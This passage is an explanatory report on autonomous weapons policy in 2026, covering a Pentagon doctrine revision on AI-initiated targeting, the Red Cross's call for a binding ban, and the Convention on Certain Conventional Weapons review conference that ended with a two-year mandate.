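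This policy may already have changed. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg also found that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new doctrine envisions systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. It says the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

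The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding international ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrictions on all others, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It is concerned more with a weapon's effects than with its individual moves. The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, which is difficult if they can't predict or limit what a weapon will do. On this view, a missile defence system might still be acceptable even if nobody can predict exactly when it will fire, as long as its operators can confine it to incoming missiles over an empty stretch of sea.

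Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. On 4 September 2026 the treaty's expert group agreed on elements for a possible agreement but left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). Before the treaty's five-yearly Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

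The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. The member states gave the experts two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding agreement was still possible. It would need the consent of all member states. Some observers and former military officials think governments should be ready to negotiate outside the convention if they can't get that consent.
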